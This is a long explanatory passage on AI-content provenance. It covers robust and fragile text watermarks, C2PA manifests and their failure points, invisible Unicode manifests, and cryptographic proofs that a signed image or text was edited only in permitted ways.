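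### One mark that lasts and one that breaks

Feng and colleagues use a robust mark to survive editing and a separate, fragile mark to detect it. The fragile mark's context is the whole text so far, so it breaks from the first changed word on. The two marks share the 30 rounds of SynthID-Text's tournament. The software ignores differences in capitals and spacing, as well as invisible characters and lookalike letters, so pasting the text into another program doesn't count as an edit.

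In one example, changing nine of 200 words turned a favourable article about tiki bars into an unfavourable one. The robust mark's score fell only from 11.29 to 10.63, while the fragile mark's score fell from 9.63 to −0.78. Across all the tests, the fragile mark exposed 89.5% to 100% of altered texts, with false alarms on 1% of intact ones. No single watermark exposed more than 23.1% of altered texts.

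Giving the fragile mark fewer rounds makes the robust one stronger. In one set of tests, reducing the fragile mark from half of the rounds to a fifth raised detection after paraphrasing from 82.0% to 92.4%, while the proportion of reversed texts it exposed fell only from 99.4% to 97.2%.

The altered texts in these tests had 5% or 10% of their tokens replaced, or enough words changed to reverse their sentiment. A single inserted "not" is harder to detect, because the fragile mark stays intact up to that word. The table gives estimates for the honeybee paragraph, assuming each mark is as strong as the green list in the earlier example and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of intact texts.

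| Tokens before the inserted "not" | Average robust score | Average fragile score | Chance of exposing the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.0 | 0.7 | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 95% |
| 150 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 39% |
| 180 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 7% |

Feng and colleagues recognise that edits to the final words do little damage to the fragile mark. They suggest scoring the end of the text separately but leave that to future work. They report no tests of whether the mark can show where an edit was made. In principle, a checker could roughly locate the first change by finding where the fragile signal stops, but this would give no information about later changes.

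An earlier design, *Bileve* (2024), pairs a statistical mark with a digital signature. When Feng and colleagues ran its official code, the signature failed on 91.1% of unedited texts. The signature covers the model's exact tokens, and converting the finished text back into tokens doesn't always reproduce them. It also covers only the first 44 tokens. The next 512, which carry the signature, have no protection of their own.

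A mark tied to meaning can still miss a reversed sentence. Feng and colleagues tested one such mark, SIR, and it exposed between 0% and 10.7% of altered texts. Its designers wanted it to survive rewording. But a sentence and its negation share a topic and almost all their words, so their embeddings can be very similar. A semantic mark would need an encoder that separates contradictions while keeping paraphrases together.

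### Reading the two marks together

Two marks, each present or absent, give four possible results.

| Robust mark | Fragile mark | What a careful verifier may say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | The wording is very probably the model's, at least until near the end | Whether someone changed the last words or cut the ending, and whether the content is true |
| Found | Not found | The text contains wording from the model, and something has changed | What changed, who changed it and whether the meaning is different |
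| Not found | Found | The result is inconsistent and needs another check | Whether the robust test missed the mark or used the wrong key |
| Not found | Not found | The test found no evidence of this model | Whether a person, another model or a heavily edited output is the source |

Feng and colleagues use three verdicts (intact, tampered and no watermark) and count a text with a fragile mark but no robust one as "no watermark". This discards strong evidence, because in the example above only about two in ten million unmarked texts would reach the fragile threshold by chance.

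"Tampered" is also too strong for the second row of the table. If the beekeeper writes "Dear Anna" above the pasted paragraph and the checker tests the whole email, the greeting changes the context of every later token and the fragile mark disappears. The same happens if someone quotes the paragraph without its first sentence. But if a colleague cuts the last three sentences, the remaining tokens keep their contexts and the text can still count as intact, even if the missing sentences contained the allergy warning. "Altered" would be fairer, and the verifier should compare the text with a stored original, if there is one, before accusing anyone.

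### Who is harmed by a wrong verdict?

When someone reverses the sentence about allergies, a reader who trusts it is the first person at risk, and the provider may then get the blame for the advice. Anthropic warns that people may modify or excerpt marked content after Claude has processed it. A fragile mark or a stored output would give the provider better evidence than a general warning.

Conversely, if the model did write dangerous advice, its provider could wrongly claim that someone edited the text. The injured reader can't test that claim if only the provider has the keys and records. *Bileve* was designed to distinguish harmful text that a model produced from harmless output that someone altered, but a court would need a method that works reliably on the text as people receive it.

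Writers face a different risk, because a model's corrections can put a watermark in their own work. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) gives the example of a press release that people write and Claude only cleans up or translates. Anthropic replies that if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the mark can be only in those corrections, and there may be too few of them for the mark to be detected.

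That is reassuring for short texts but less so for long ones, where a smaller share of edited words can trigger a flag. In the green-list example, if the model chose a tenth of the words in a 200-token text, the average z would be 0.7 and the detector would flag fewer than one such text in 2,000. With the same share of corrections in a 6,400-token thesis chapter, the average z would be 4 and the detector would flag about half of such chapters. Grammar corrections usually leave the model less choice of words than free writing does, so the real rate should be lower.

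Adding a fragile mark doesn't protect the writer. The first section's essay, which Claude translated from Portuguese, would carry both marks, so the verdict would be "intact". Other kinds of detector have a similar weakness. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) describes a detector that identifies a model's text from the model's internal activity. The detector became slightly less accurate when a program had paraphrased the human texts as well.

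Someone who reads many AI drafts and then writes her own version may also pick up some of the pattern. Lin and colleagues point out that the usual guarantee against false positives doesn't cover her, because it assumes the writer has never seen marked text. Their stronger guarantee covers her if her version is far from every output she saw.

A school could protect writers by raising the threshold from 4 to 6, which would clear nearly all of the lightly corrected thesis chapters. The higher threshold would do little to help the provider blamed for the inserted "not", because the altered paragraph still averages 7.02.

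## How does a C2PA manifest record edits, and where does the record break?

A C2PA manifest, the signed record attached to a file, can list the changes made to that file. A text watermark is part of the wording, so even using a robust one and a fragile one together can only show that the text has changed. However, the C2PA format suits pictures, video and sound much better than text.

### One picture, four manifests

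Suppose an AI model generates a picture of a honeybee swarm for a newspaper article, an editor crops it, and a designer places the crop on a photograph of an orchard. If the camera and all the programs support C2PA, the finished file contains four manifests.

| Manifest | Signer | Actions | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Swarm | AI provider | Created by a generative model | None |
| 2. Cropped swarm | Photo editor | Opened, cropped | Swarm (parent) |
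| 3. Orchard | Camera | Created by a camera | None |
| 4. Illustration | Layout program | Opened, placed | Orchard (parent), cropped swarm (component) |

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2025), the technical specification for version 2.3, gives each manifest three parts:

- The assertions are individual statements about the file, such as the actions in the table, the camera's settings or a small preview. One assertion contains a hash of the picture.
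- The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each one.
- The signature covers the claim.

If someone later changes an assertion, it no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they change the hash as well, the signature is no longer valid.

Ingredients are the earlier files that went into the new one. An ingredient can be a parent, which someone opened and changed, or a component, which someone placed into another file. A third type covers material such as a prompt given to an AI model. When a program uses an ingredient, it should copy the ingredient's manifests into the new file. The AI provider's manifest can therefore reach the finished illustration even though the designer never opened the full swarm picture.

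The entries needn't describe every step. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends a new manifest only for significant events, such as creating or exporting a file, because signing takes time and long chains are harder to check. One manifest may therefore cover hours of retouching. Version 2.3 recommends that programs declare whether their list of actions is complete.

### How a validator follows the chain

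A validator is a program that checks manifests. For the illustration, it works roughly like this:

1. It finds the active manifest, which is the last one in the file and here comes from the layout program.
2. It checks the signature and the signer's certificate, which links the signing key to a named company or product. It also checks whether the certificate comes from an issuer on its trust list.
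3. It compares each assertion with its hash in the claim.
4. It computes the hash of the picture and compares it with the one in the manifest.
5. It follows the ingredient entries back to the earlier manifests and checks those too.

The fourth step works only for the active manifest. The finished file no longer contains the full swarm picture or the orchard without bees, so the validator has nothing to compare their hashes with. It can confirm that the AI provider signed a picture with a certain hash, and that the photo editor signed an entry about opening and cropping that picture. But unless the newspaper kept the earlier files, a reader has to trust the software's record that the picture was only cropped. The cryptographic proofs in the next section are meant to make that trust unnecessary.

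### Removing a detail without breaking the signature

The orchard photograph's manifest may include an assertion giving the location of the photographer's home. The layout program can redact that assertion by deleting it or overwriting its contents with zeros. The camera's signature remains valid because it covers the assertion's hash, not the assertion itself.

When a program redacts an assertion from an earlier manifest, the new manifest has to list that assertion's label. A reader can then see that camera metadata, for example, was removed, but not what it contained. Programs are not allowed to redact the list of actions or the hash of the content.

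However, they may redact links to ingredients. For example, a program that later uses the finished illustration in a poster can redact the entry that links to the cropped swarm. It must then also remove that picture's manifest if nothing else refers to it. The "placed" action and the record of the redaction would remain, so a reader would know that the designer had placed something on the photograph, but might not learn that an AI model had made it.

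A program that changes only the record, not the picture, can add an update manifest. This manifest has no new hash of the content and exactly one ingredient, the file it updates. The only actions it may list are opening, publishing, redacting and editing metadata, because any other action would imply a change to the picture. It can also add a trusted time-stamp, for instance if the camera was offline when it signed the photograph.

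### What the signature vouches for

A valid signature shows who signed a claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claim is true. The guiding principles in C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the January edition of the specification, limit validation to whether the assertions belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering.

The signer is usually a device or program, not a person. In 2024, version 2.0 of the specification removed named people from several parts of the manifest and introduced a default trust list for hardware and software. Programs put captions and other information typed by a person in a separate list that the signer doesn't vouch for. A manifest can therefore help answer the first section's question about what changed, but usually not the one about who changed it.

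The record also depends on each vendor's software. C2PA (2025) says its specifications define how programs should create and check manifests, but not how vendors implement this. Default settings can matter a lot. The Content Authenticity Initiative (2026) changed its signing tool to add the source file as the parent ingredient automatically. Before that, users had to set the parent themselves, and if they forgot, the tool could produce a correctly signed file with no link to its source.

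### Recovering a lost manifest

The exact hash in a manifest is its hard binding to the content. Saving the illustration at slightly lower quality breaks that binding, even if nobody can see the difference. A manifest can also have soft bindings, which link it to the content through a watermark or fingerprint and tolerate some change.

Soft bindings are useful because manifests often get lost. C2PA's guidance warns that platforms without support for the format may routinely remove or corrupt them, especially social networks that display resized copies. It adds that many publishers, including the *New York Times*, remove image metadata, although its source is from 2019. The guidance doesn't measure how often particular platforms drop manifests.

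The newspaper can prepare for this when it publishes the illustration:

1. Its software adds an invisible watermark with an identifier to the picture and stores a copy of the manifests in a searchable repository.
2. A social network resizes the picture and drops the manifests.
3. A reader's software finds the identifier in the resized copy and requests the matching manifests from the repository.
4. The software compares the copy's fingerprint with one stored in the recovered manifest, in case someone has transferred the watermark to a different picture.

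Without a watermark, the software can search by fingerprint alone. Fingerprints also match similar pictures, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result. As with stored text outputs, chance matches probably become more common as the repository grows.

The recovered history ends when the newspaper published the picture. The hard binding won't match the resized copy, so it can't show whether someone also retouched the picture afterwards. A small but important change, such as a different number on a sign, might leave the fingerprint almost the same. A robust text watermark has the same weakness and can fail to reveal an inserted "not".

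Repositories can also expose a false history. In one of C2PA's examples, someone replaces the manifest of an old video of civil unrest and presents the video as recent. A news producer searches by soft binding and finds the original manifest, which has an earlier time-stamp.

### Which edits the image watermark survives

Recovery through a watermark works only if the watermark is still readable. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, tested Pixel Seal, a Meta watermark that hides 256 bits in an image. They applied three common kinds of processing to 500 AI images and measured the share of bits the detector read correctly. Guessing would get 50% of the bits right, and they counted a watermark as detected above 75%.

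| Processing | Bits correct in the worst image |
|---|---|
| None | 97.3% |
| JPEG compression | 97.3% |
| 10% crop, then resizing | 90.2% |
| Simulated screenshot | 90.6% |

The detector found the watermark every time. The 75% threshold is very strict, since an unmarked picture would have to match 192 of the 256 bits by chance, eight standard deviations above the average. Looking up a manifest is harder than detecting the watermark because it requires the right identifier. The cropped image with the most errors had about 25 wrong bits, so the identifier would need error correction.

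Generative editing is a more serious threat. When someone asks an AI tool to make the orchard look like evening, the tool may add random noise to the picture and then remove it step by step while following the instruction. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, explain why this can erase a watermark that nobody was trying to remove. The first step is

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

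where a is close to 1 for a light edit and close to 0 for a heavy one. The noise drowns out the watermark, which has to be faint to stay invisible. The model then rebuilds a natural-looking picture and tends to treat what remains of the watermark as more noise.

Suppose a watermark spreads 256 bits evenly over a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and shifts each colour value by 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. If a is 0.5, even an ideal detector with access to the original picture would read only about 96% of the bits correctly after the noise step. If a is 0.1, it would read about 72%, and that percentage is below the threshold Nemecek and colleagues used. Rebuilding the picture can't restore the lost bits, because the model works only from the noisy version.

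This calculation covers a simple watermark and a tool that adds noise directly to the pixels, but many tools work on a compressed version of the picture. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their result tables are hypothetical, so the tables don't show how often real tools erase real watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues cite stronger evidence of the risk, including a proof that generative models can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks. A tool that repaints only part of a picture might leave enough of the watermark in the rest to be detected.

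Often an AI output has no provenance record to lose. In a survey that Nemecek and colleagues cite, only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-type labels.

### Invisible manifests in plain text

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from December 2025, introduced a way to hide a manifest among the characters of a text. Unlike an image file, a paragraph in a chat window has no separate place to store one.

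Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 variation selectors, which are invisible characters for choosing between forms of the character before them. There is one for each possible value of a byte, so the software can write each byte of the manifest as one variation selector. It puts the encoded manifest in a single block, preferably at the end of the text.

The block can be much longer than the text. One manifest in the specification's examples is about 4,200 bytes, which would require about 4,200 invisible characters. The honeybee paragraph has roughly 900 visible ones. For other files, C2PA treats a manifest being larger than the content as a reason to store the manifest elsewhere.

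The manifest includes a hash of the visible text, so a validator can detect an inserted "not" anywhere in it. The fragile watermark in the previous section would probably miss one near the end. But correcting a comma causes the same hash mismatch as inserting a "not". The mismatch shows that the text has changed, but finding where requires a copy of the original.

Before hashing, the software makes one adjustment to the text, called normalisation. Some programs store "é" as a single character and others as an "e" followed by an accent. Normalisation converts both to the same form, so this difference doesn't break the hash. It doesn't convert between straight and curly quotation marks, so a word processor that changes one into the other does break the hash.

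The people who received the honeybee paragraph would mostly lose the manifest or break the hash:

- The beekeeper keeps the manifest if she copies the text to the very end and her email program preserves invisible characters. If "Dear Anna" then counts as part of the text, the hash fails.
- Her colleague probably deletes the manifest along with the last three sentences.
- The reviewer who quotes one sentence from the middle leaves the manifest behind.
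- The journalist may carry the manifest into the article, but the hash won't match the longer text. If the article has a manifest of its own, the validator finds two and may report an error.
- Anyone who retypes the paragraph loses the manifest completely, even if every word is the same.

A text watermark would survive exact retyping and might survive the colleague's cut.

### Comment blocks and web pages

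C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (July 2026) refers readers to version 2.4 of the C2PA specification. That version offers three methods for text, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports all three. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library from WritersLogic, the specification now reserves invisible characters for cases where no other method is feasible.

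For source code and similar files, version 2.4 puts a visible block in a comment. writerslogic's *c2pa-structured-text*, a companion library, produces blocks in this form. The coding agent's function from the section on refactoring might begin like this:

```python
# -----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- (reference) -----END C2PA MANIFEST-----
def order_totals(orders):
```

The reference is either a link to a manifest stored elsewhere or the encoded manifest itself. Programmers can see the block, and it doesn't affect how the code runs.

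The hash covers the exact bytes of the rest of the file, without normalisation, so it no longer matches if a formatter changes the indentation or someone renames a variable. Git can also cause a mismatch by converting line endings when someone downloads a project. The method works better for released files that should not change than for code a team is still editing, where the commit history is more informative.

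On a web page, the manifest or a link to it goes in the page's head, which browsers don't display. Copying a paragraph from the page therefore doesn't copy the manifest.

| Change | Invisible characters | Comment block | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only the visible passage | Kept if the selection includes the block and the program preserves it | Lost unless the comment is included | Lost |
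| Retyping the passage | Lost | Lost unless the block is retyped too | Lost |
| Storing accents differently | Hash still matches | Hash fails | Hash fails |
| Changing one word | Hash fails | Hash fails | Hash fails |
| Taking a short excerpt | Usually lost; otherwise the hash fails | Usually lost; otherwise the hash fails | Lost |

A linked manifest also becomes unavailable if its server shuts down. But a manifest stored elsewhere can still describe the original text after someone removes the link, if a checker can find it. A text watermark or a search of stored outputs could in principle provide the soft binding needed to find it, within the limits described in earlier sections.

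### The objection from Unicode

In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode standard, Constable and Hadley (2026) argue that C2PA's invisible method uses valid characters in a way that violates the standard's rules. A variation selector is supposed to modify the character before it, and Unicode defines which combinations are allowed. A run of thousands of selectors that encodes a file has nothing to do with that purpose.

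They also object more generally that information about AI use belongs in a higher layer, such as the markup of a web page. The committee had broadly agreed with reviewers on this in 2025, when it briefly reviewed a proposal for two invisible characters that would declare the use of AI. The reviewers warned that invisible control characters may disrupt searching and the display of text, and that Unicode had already deprecated or abandoned several similar mechanisms.

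Constable and Hadley concede that the practical part of this objection hardly applies to C2PA's design, which is unlikely to affect search or display. The remaining objection concerns conformance and the purpose of plain text. It could still matter in practice, because a developer who follows the Unicode rules would have good reason to remove thousands of misplaced selectors.

The paper makes no formal proposal, but it raises the question of whether Unicode should clarify its rules, work more closely with C2PA, or contact the European officials writing guidance on marking AI content, since legal duties may have prompted the invisible method. Version 2.4 keeps that method in the standard but partly addresses the objection by restricting it and offering visible alternatives, although C2PA may have had other reasons for the change.

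### Genuine signatures on misleading histories

Combining pictures can also produce a misleading manifest that passes every check. In 2025, a Nikon camera signed a multiple exposure that included a picture without credentials. The signature was genuine and the hash matched the file, but the manifest attributed the whole picture to the camera. It should have listed the earlier picture as an ingredient of unknown origin. Nikon responded by revoking the certificates for its authenticity service.

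Revoking certificates affects honest photographers too. Under the C2PA specification, revoking the signer's certificate invalidates any manifest that lacks a trusted time-stamp. With a time-stamp, a validator can check whether the certificate was still valid when the camera signed the picture. This protects honest photographs signed before the revocation, but it could also protect misleading ones.

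Nemecek and colleagues studied a different failure, in which a valid manifest describes only human editing while a watermark identifies the picture as AI-generated. The Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking site didn't detect the conflict because it reads only the manifest. It labelled the same picture AI-generated or human-edited depending on which manifest was attached. The only warning it showed was about an unrecognised issuer for the researchers' certificate.

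Under C2PA's guidance, programs that create content should state where it came from. But a program that opens an unlabelled file may have no information about its origin to pass on, and the specification doesn't require it to check for a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues suggest adding that requirement. They also tested a joint audit that compares the manifest with the watermark.

| Manifest | Watermark | What the audit concludes | Test images |
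|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not found | No evidence from either source | 500 |
| None | Found | AI-generated, with no recorded history | 500 |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | The two signals agree | 500 |
| Valid, doesn't mention AI | Found | The two signals contradict each other | 2,000 |
| Valid | Not found | The manifest is the only evidence | 0 |

The audit classified all 3,500 images correctly. Of these, 2,000 were contradictory, and 1,500 of those had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. Since the audit missed none of the 2,000, its miss rate for similar images is probably below 0.15%.

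Other images could be harder to audit. The researchers used one unusually robust watermark and controlled both the marking and the checking. They tested no images with a valid manifest and no watermark, a category that includes ordinary signed photographs. If heavy generative editing erased the watermark from a misleading picture, that picture would fall into the same category, and the audit would find no contradiction.

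An audit also has to read the whole chain of manifests. In the newspaper's illustration, the layout program's manifest doesn't mention AI, but the swarm may still carry its generator's watermark. An audit that read only the active manifest would find a contradiction, even though the AI provider's earlier manifest in the same file discloses the model.

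## Can cryptography prove that an edit was a permitted one?

When a newspaper crops the AI picture of the honeybee swarm, the AI provider's signature no longer matches the image, and a manifest only lets readers trust the newspaper's software instead. Cryptographers have therefore looked for evidence anyone can check that a new version was made from a signed original by an allowed operation.

### Quoting from a signed text

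For text, the simplest edit to allow is removing parts. A redactable signature remains valid when someone removes parts of the signed document, even without the signer's secret key. *Redactable vs. Sanitizable Signatures* (Samelin, Pöhls and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes this from a sanitizable signature, which lets someone replace certain blocks with any text. A provider could hardly vouch for a block that may contain anything, so redactable signatures are more useful for showing where a text came from.

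Boyar, Erfurth and colleagues (2022), in *Quotable Signatures for Authenticating Shared Quotes*, describe a signature designed for quotation. Suppose a provider signs the eight-sentence honeybee paragraph. Its software hashes each sentence, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. The provider signs the root. If a reviewer later quotes sentences 3 and 4, the tree looks like this:

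```
root, signed by the provider
├── sentences 1–4
│   ├── sentences 1–2: hash supplied by the reviewer
│   └── sentences 3–4: hash computed from the quotation
└── sentences 5–8: hash supplied by the reviewer
```

The reviewer publishes the two sentences, their positions, the two supplied hashes and the provider's signature. The reader's software then does the following:

1. It hashes sentences 3 and 4 and combines the results.
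2. It combines that hash with the one for sentences 1 and 2.
3. It combines the result with the hash for sentences 5 to 8, which gives the root.
4. It checks the provider's signature on the root.

If one letter of the quotation is wrong, the root changes and the signature fails. Boyar and colleagues also add one prefix before hashing a sentence and a different one before hashing a pair of hashes. Without the prefixes, someone could pass off a pair of hashes as a sentence from the text.

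This works however short the quotation is. A single sentence of 25 tokens is usually too short for a watermark detector, but verifying it here takes only three hashes and the signature. An unbroken quotation from a text of 1,000 sentences needs at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. Scattered quotations need more, up to 500 if someone quotes every second sentence.

The colleague who cut the last three sentences of the honeybee paragraph could prove that the other five were original with two hashes. The editor who changed a dozen words and a date could prove only the sentences she left alone. If the provider had hashed single words instead, she could prove every word that survived, but it would also be easier to make misleading cuts. Someone could shorten "A swarm is not usually aggressive" to "A swarm is usually aggressive" and still have a valid signature. The reader's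 software could show that a word is missing after "is", but not which one. Boyar and colleagues suggest that signers could forbid quotations with gaps, or partial quotations of sentences that contain words like "not" or "never".

Quoting complete sentences can mislead too. If sentence 5 begins "This is a common myth", a quotation of only sentences 3 and 4 is genuine but reverses the paragraph's point. The signature proves the source, wording and position of the quoted sentences, but the reader learns only how much context is missing, not what it says.

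The missing text isn't fully secret either. A quotation of sentence 3 alone has to include the hash of sentence 4 on its own, so anyone can check a guess at sentence 4 by hashing it and comparing. Boyar and colleagues accept this because their signatures aren't meant to keep the unquoted text private. Redactable signatures are meant to keep removed text private, and modern ones usually also hide where the cuts are. Hiding the cuts would be a drawback for quotations, because a reader couldn't tell whether two sentences were adjacent in the original or pages apart.

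### What a proof about a picture states

A crop only removes pixels, so a redactable signature can cover it. Resizing computes new pixel values, and a hash tree can't show that they came from the old ones, so zero-knowledge proofs are useful here.

Cryptographic proofs of an edit are needed only if a newspaper wants to keep the original private. As *ZK-IMG* (2022) points out, if the newspaper could release the original, a reader could repeat the edits and compare the results.

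Datta, Chen and Boneh, in *VerITAS*, state exactly what the newspaper proves. It knows an original picture w and a signature σ such that

f(w) = x and Verify(vk, w, σ) = 1

Readers can see the published picture x, the edit f and the signer's public key vk, but not the original w or its signature σ. For a crop, f(w) = x means that every published pixel equals the pixel at a stated position in the signed original. For a resize, it means that every published pixel is the correctly rounded weighted average of four original pixels under a standard resizing formula.

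The reader has to trust the signer, which may be a camera or an AI provider, to protect its key and sign only pictures it made. Some proof systems also require the reader to trust that whoever generated the system's public keys did so honestly. The reader doesn't have to trust the newspaper or its editing software.

Someone still has to decide which edits are acceptable. Datta and colleagues use a list from the Associated Press, but they point out that even an edit on the list can change a picture's meaning. If a photograph shows Alice and Bob, an editor can crop out Alice, claim that Bob was alone and attach a valid proof of the crop.

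### From thumbnails to full-size photographs

*PhotoProof* (Naveh and Tromer, 2016) presented the first working system of this kind. An administrator chooses the permitted edits, and each editor replaces the previous proof with a new one that covers the whole history. The next editor needs only the latest picture and its proof, not the camera's original. For a 128-by-128-pixel picture, making a proof took 306 seconds and checking it took half a second. The proof was 2.67 kilobytes.

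Larger pictures are difficult mainly because of the signature. A signer hashes the picture before signing it, so the editor has to prove that the hash of a hidden 90-megabyte file is correct. Standard hash functions consist of many small logical steps that are expensive to prove. VerITAS has two ways around this:

- A camera uses a hash that consists mostly of multiplication and addition. For a photograph of 30 megapixels, proving the hash took 24 minutes, but checking it took about 3 minutes. Another version took an hour to prove and 0.22 seconds to check.
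- A signer with powerful computers, such as an AI provider, signs a different kind of summary that fits directly into the proof of the edit. The editor then skips the hash proof. Computing this summary took 20 seconds and 19 gigabytes of memory, too much for a camera.

The edit needs its own proof. Datta and colleagues used a machine with 131 gigabytes of memory to prove edits that reduced a 33-megapixel picture to 2,048 by 1,365 pixels. Proving a crop took 2.3 minutes, plus 2.6 minutes of preparation. Proving a resize took 3.2 minutes per colour channel, plus 5.9 minutes of preparation. The proofs took up 100 to 200 kilobytes, and a browser could check them in about 2 seconds.

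In *VIMz*, Dziembowski, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh set out to generate proofs on an ordinary laptop. Their software processes a picture row by row and folds each step into a running proof, so it never has to hold the whole computation in memory. On a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, proving a resize took 3 minutes for an HD picture and 22 minutes for a 4K one. Proving a crop took 15 minutes and 2 hours respectively, partly because a software fault forced the researchers to use a slower program. The proofs were about 10 kilobytes, and checking an HD proof took less than a second.

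Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, ran these systems and two versions of their own on the same laptop, with 36 gigabytes of memory. In the table, each system proves both the hash and a crop that keeps half the picture. One megapixel here means 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

| System | Proving, 1 megapixel | Checking, 1 megapixel | Proof size, 1 megapixel | Proving, 33 megapixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
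| VerITAS | 47 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 0.8 MB | Out of memory above 4 megapixels |
| VIMz | 4.9 minutes | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 MB | 112 minutes |
| HyperVerITAS, fastest version | 7 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 85 MB | 6.7 minutes |
| HyperVerITAS, small proofs | 32 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 0.05 MB | No result above 8 megapixels |

An uncompressed one-megapixel colour picture takes up about 3 megabytes, so the fastest version's proof is 27 times as large as the picture it hides. The version with small proofs seems much more practical for a web page.

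Greiner and colleagues also found a privacy leak in VerITAS. To convert a pixel to grey, the software adds 30% of its red value, 59% of its green value and 11% of its blue value, then rounds the result. VerITAS gives readers the rounding remainders so they can check the arithmetic exactly. Each remainder rules out about 99% of the colours that would otherwise fit the grey value. Greiner and colleagues warn that someone could use the remainders to closely reconstruct the original image. HyperVerITAS hides the remainders and proves only that they are small.

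The tests all covered edits to a single picture, but the designer who placed the cropped swarm on a photograph of an orchard would need a proof about two signed originals. Products are further behind. Succinct's ZCAM tool proves that a photograph is an unedited capture, and the company lists proofs of later edits as future work.

### Proofs about hidden metadata

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover the information attached to a picture. The orchard photograph's manifest contained the location of the photographer's home, and C2PA lets a program delete that entry while keeping its hash. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) suggests replacing the deleted entry with a proof, for example that the camera was within 50 kilometres of Valencia.

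Their software made such a proof in 0.64 seconds on a laptop and checked it in 0.22 seconds. The proof is 768 bytes. The distance formula is an approximation, but at the scale of a city its error was almost always below about 36 metres. The proof doesn't use the picture's pixels, so it can't show whether someone edited them.

The proof is useful only if the hidden coordinates are the ones the camera signed. Awan and Collomosse rely on the remaining hash to connect the two, but the statement they define requires only that some hidden value passes the distance test, not that it matches the hash. Someone could therefore delete a location in Lisbon and make a valid proof with invented coordinates near Valencia. A working system would need to check both the distance and the hash, which would probably make the proof slower.

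Answering too many questions also reveals the secret. If a service will prove whether a photograph was taken within any area a user names, the user can keep asking about smaller areas until the photographer's home is easy to find.

The same method can hide the fingerprint that a checker uses to confirm that a recovered manifest belongs to a picture. Awan and Collomosse copied watermarks from one picture to another 2,000 times. Checks using the best fingerprint caught every copy, while checks using one from a general-purpose image classifier caught only 21%. The proof can show that two fingerprints are close, but it can't make a poor fingerprint better at telling pictures apart.

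### Can anyone prove a fair paraphrase?

A computer can check whether an edit is a crop because a crop has an exact definition, but there is no agreed test for whether a paraphrase keeps the same meaning. If a student paraphrases "Half the colony leaves with the old queen" as "The former queen takes many of the bees with her", readers will disagree about whether "many" is an acceptable substitute for "half".

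One could use a measurable substitute for meaning, such as the distance between two sentence embeddings. Awan and Collomosse's calculation for comparing hidden faces would also work for embeddings. But a sentence and its negation can have similar embeddings, so the proof could still be valid after someone inserted "not" into the allergy warning. Using a language model to check whether two texts agree has a similar weakness, because a proof could establish only what the model output, not whether it was correct.

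Someone who edits a text with a model can in principle prove which model they used. Suppose a provider publishes a hash of a translation model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A translator who uses the model to turn an English text into Spanish could then prove that the English text has a valid signature and that the published Spanish text is exactly what the model returned for it, given a certain instruction and random seed. The translator can do this without revealing the English text.

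The instruction has to be public, because "translate this and reverse the safety advice" would produce an equally valid proof. Even with an honest instruction, the model may mistranslate a sentence, and the proof would still be valid. If the Spanish editor then improves one word, the text no longer matches the model's output. She would have to publish the model's version as well and show what she changed.

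Such proofs take a long time to generate because language models are so large. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so reading the 200-token honeybee paragraph and writing 250 tokens of Spanish takes about 3.6 trillion multiplications. In 2016, Naveh and Tromer put the proving time at about 0.1 milliseconds per operation. At that rate, proving the translation would take about 11 years.

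Newer proofs check many multiplications together. The camera hash in VerITAS multiplies 90 million colour values by a table with 128 rows, which is 11.5 billion multiplications, or 13 days' work at the 2016 rate. The proof took 24 minutes, partly because the software gives the results random weights, adds them up and checks only the total. A wrong set of results would almost never have the right total. Most of a language model's work is multiplication of this kind, so the same shortcut applies.

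The fastest version of HyperVerITAS needed 6.7 minutes and 27 gigabytes of memory for a 33-megapixel picture. The model has about 80 times as many parameters as such a picture has colour values. If time and memory grow in proportion to the number of stored values, a very rough estimate for proving the translation is nine hours and 2 terabytes. The model's other calculations would add to this, while graphics cards and methods designed for language models could reduce it a lot. Needing that much time and memory might be acceptable for a document in a court case, but not for every answer from a chatbot.

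Proof systems also calculate with whole numbers, while language models normally use decimals, so the provider would have to prove the calculations of a rounded version of the model. If the rounding changed one close choice between two words, all the text after it could differ from what the chatbot wrote. The provider could avoid this by using the rounded version for the chatbot as well.

### Trusting a chip instead

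A provider can instead run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to inspect or alter. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that a program with a certain hash received a certain input and returned a certain output. The model runs as it normally would, so this should take far less computation than a proof.

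Naveh and Tromer describe CertiPics, a system older than PhotoProof, in which people edited pictures with approved programs on a computer with a security chip. The system kept an unforgeable log of the edits. A reader had to check the whole log, which revealed every step and grew with each edit. PhotoProof's proofs stay the same size and don't reveal which edits someone made.

An attestation also depends on a different assumption, that the chip's manufacturer can be trusted and nobody has broken into the chip. Dziembowski and colleagues count this as an additional layer of trust. Datta and colleagues note that a Leica camera keeps its signing key in such a chip, which makes the key harder, but not impossible, to extract.

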